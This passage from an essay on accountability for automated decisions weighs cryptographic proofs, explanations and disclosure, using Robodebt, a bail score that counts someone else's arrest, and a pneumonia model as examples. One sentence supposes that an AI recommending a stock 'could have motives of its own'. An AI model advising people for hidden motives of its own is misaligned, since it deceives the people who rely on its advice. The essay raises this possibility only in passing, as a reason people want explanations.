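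A plain account of a rule can help people correct mistakes made under it, as the Australian government's "Robodebt" system shows. To find people who had received too much in benefits, the system spread each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. If someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, it counted $1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those in which the person had no work and was entitled to benefits. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed explanation of their own case. If the government had instead committed to the formula and proved that each debt followed from it, every mistaken notice would have come with a valid proof.

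Vredenburgh proposes a fairly modest right. Institutions would have to describe their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them and provide free experts to help people use this information. Vredenburgh expects simplified models to make even complex algorithms explicable at low cost, which looks optimistic after Bordt and colleagues' findings. Where that fails, an institution may not use an opaque procedure that imposes serious harms if people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. This ban could apply to a deep network that helps decide who goes to jail, regardless of its certificates.

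Lazar argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the public, and only partly to the person a decision affects. Officials hold power because citizens authorised them to, and citizens need to be able to tell whether officials are using it properly. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 litter wardens through a secret computer draw and keeps no record. A warden tells you to pick up some rubbish, but cannot show that the town appointed them. Lazar concludes that the wardens have no real authority over you.

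Cryptography could solve the wardens' problem. If the town published a commitment to the list of names, each warden could prove that they were on it. Proofs can also show the public that an agency used the model it had committed to and applied the same rule to everyone. But Lazar also requires that people know the rules in advance, and a hidden formula fails that condition even if the agency cannot change it. Citizens must also be able to judge whether the agency used appropriate evidence and made the decision for the right reasons.

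Lazar supports this last demand by imagining someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does well. That person seems less in control of their life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The comparison applies less well to a certified model, whose good results are not luck. Still, a community that follows a model it does not understand cannot say whether it agrees with the model's reasons, and Lazar thinks this makes the community less self-governing. This will not persuade people who care only about results, but Lazar replies that citizens have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

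In an earlier draft, *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar suggests that officials can explain a system privately to the public's representatives where publicity would let people game it or would help a military enemy. A tax authority with a good reason for secrecy could therefore explain its rule to a parliamentary committee and prove to taxpayers that it applied that rule to them, instead of publishing the rule or offering only a proof.

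Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), however, argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, although explanations can still be useful. If they are correct, an agency may wrong nobody merely by giving no reasons, but it would still need some way to find its mistakes.

### The arrest that belongs to someone else

In the earlier example, the defendant's 12 points include three for another person's arrest. The correct total is 9, which is below the threshold, but the county's proof of 12 is valid.

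A supporter of proofs could reply that the county chose a poor specification. It could have required every arrest in the record to include a fingerprint matching the defendant's. No valid proof would then have been possible, and the county would have found the mistake before the hearing. But this check works only because somebody thought of mistaken identity beforehand, and it would not catch a court date that a clerk wrongly marked as missed. The county could also check missed dates against, say, the courtroom's attendance list, but that list could be wrong too. Eventually the truth depends on facts outside any database, and the defendant may be the only person who knows them.

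High overall accuracy does not help either. Suppose the county scores 10,000 people a year and 100 of them have somebody else's arrest on file. Even if all 100 of their scores are wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, so a certificate that allows a 12% error rate could easily remain valid.

The defendant, however, would recognise the mistake immediately if shown the facts the score used. A copy of the record would be enough if there were only three facts, but with more than 130 factors, as in COMPAS, it helps to know which ones mattered. A defendant who is told "with one arrest fewer, you would have 9 points" has a reason to look up that arrest and show the judge that it is not theirs. The county can then use a proof to show that it ran the corrected record through the same formula.

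A property can also be true and useful for one purpose but dangerous for another. One network that predicted deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as safer than average. The prediction matched the hospital data because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. London proposes restricting each system to the exact task on which researchers have tested it. That would prevent the harm if somebody noticed that predicting deaths and deciding whom to send home were different tasks, and a doctor who can see that asthma lowers the predicted risk has an obvious reason to ask why.

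### Convincing without giving reasons

Where a computer can check the property, proofs are more reliable than explanations. LIME and SHAP can give conflicting accounts of the same decision, while a cheat has almost no chance of getting a false statement past a sound proof system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi object that "good explanations are compressions, not cryptography." They compare a zero-knowledge proof to an oracle's prophecy, which the listener has reason to believe without learning why it is true. In their example, an AI recommends buying a stock. An investor could rely on the AI's past successes, but might prefer reasons based on the company's business, especially if the AI could have motives of its own. The investor can check those reasons against the company's accounts, and may notice that conditions have changed since the AI's earlier successes.

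A zero-knowledge proof is supposed to reveal nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves, so better cryptography would not remove this objection. Only proving a more informative statement helps, for example, that one fewer arrest would bring the total below 10. That statement explains the decision, and the proof gives the defendant reason to believe it.

Giving up secrecy would not be enough to produce understanding either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a complete record of a network's calculation on one input is itself a formal proof of the output. The record hides nothing but is far too long to explain much. Developers of expert systems, early AI programs that reasoned from rules, met a milder version of this problem decades ago. Their programs could list every rule that had led to a conclusion, but according to *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues,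 2020), a major complaint was that the lists did not convey the program's overall goals or strategy.

Čyras and colleagues suggest asking what the recipient will do with an explanation. An engineer looking for a rounding error may want every step of the calculation. The defendant with 12 points needs the three lines that show where the points came from.

### Guarantees, statistics and explanations

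Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, compare explanation with two other ways to hold AI systems accountable.

One basis for confidence without understanding is a theoretical guarantee, such as the proofs behind encryption. A lottery is another example, since people accept a draw as fair if it followed the agreed process, even though nobody can explain why a particular number came up. The group considers guarantees the "gold standard" when people can state both a problem and its solution completely in formal terms, but it thinks most problems are not like this.

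Statistical evidence can also justify confidence without an explanation. If an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, an airline may not need to know how it makes each decision. This works when people agree on how to measure success and can tolerate some failures while they gather evidence. It suits strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries from a badly designed product whatever its reasons for the design. Statistics are sometimes the only way to detect subtle discrimination, but they cannot establish who was at fault in a single case.

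The group recommends explanations when the goals are unclear, the problem is only partly specified or the inputs may be wrong. It defines an explanation as an account of how far a given input influenced the result. But explanations take engineering effort, and a requirement to provide them may lead a company to reject a more accurate system. They can also fail when a dispute depends on something that nobody recorded. If a company never collected people's ages, for example, nobody can tell from its data which other facts are proxies for age.

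Because of these drawbacks, society does not demand an explanation for every decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that people usually expect one when the decision affects somebody else, when it would be useful to know about a mistake and when there is reason to suspect one. The suspicion may come from doubtful inputs, a baffling result or distrust of the decision-maker. A proof of inference helps most with distrust. It does not check the inputs, and it can make a baffling result harder to understand by ruling out the simple possibility that somebody changed the number by hand.

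As the group predicted in 2017, new technology has changed these trade-offs. Cryptographers can now give guarantees about networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a property certificate can turn a statistical result into a proved statement. But bail is no easier to formalise, because people still disagree about how many needless detentions are worth accepting to prevent one missed hearing, and a proof system cannot resolve that disagreement.

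The table compares the options for each purpose an explanation might serve, assuming that the operator has published a single commitment for everyone, the explanation is accurate, and disclosure includes the affected person's own record.

| End | Proof | Explanation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rule for all | Yes, if every decision comes with a proof | No, one person's explanation says little about other cases | Only if someone can rerun other people's cases |
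| Right version used | Yes, if officials approved the committed version | Not without a further check | Only if someone reruns the decision |
| Facts correct | No, it shows only that the calculation used the record | Not by itself, but it shows which facts are worth checking | Not by itself, but the person can look for mistakes in the record |
| No unlawful ground | Can rule out a named input or certify a stated test, but may miss stand-ins | May reveal a suspicious factor, but rarely settles the matter | Experts can search for one, with less success in a deep network |
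| Ability to contest | Little, unless the proved statement includes a reason | Yes, if there is also somewhere to appeal | Yes for a short formula, but experts may be needed for a network |
| Guidance for next time | Only if the statement names a change that would be enough | Yes, if it names changes that the person can make | Yes for a short formula; for a network, someone has to test changed records |
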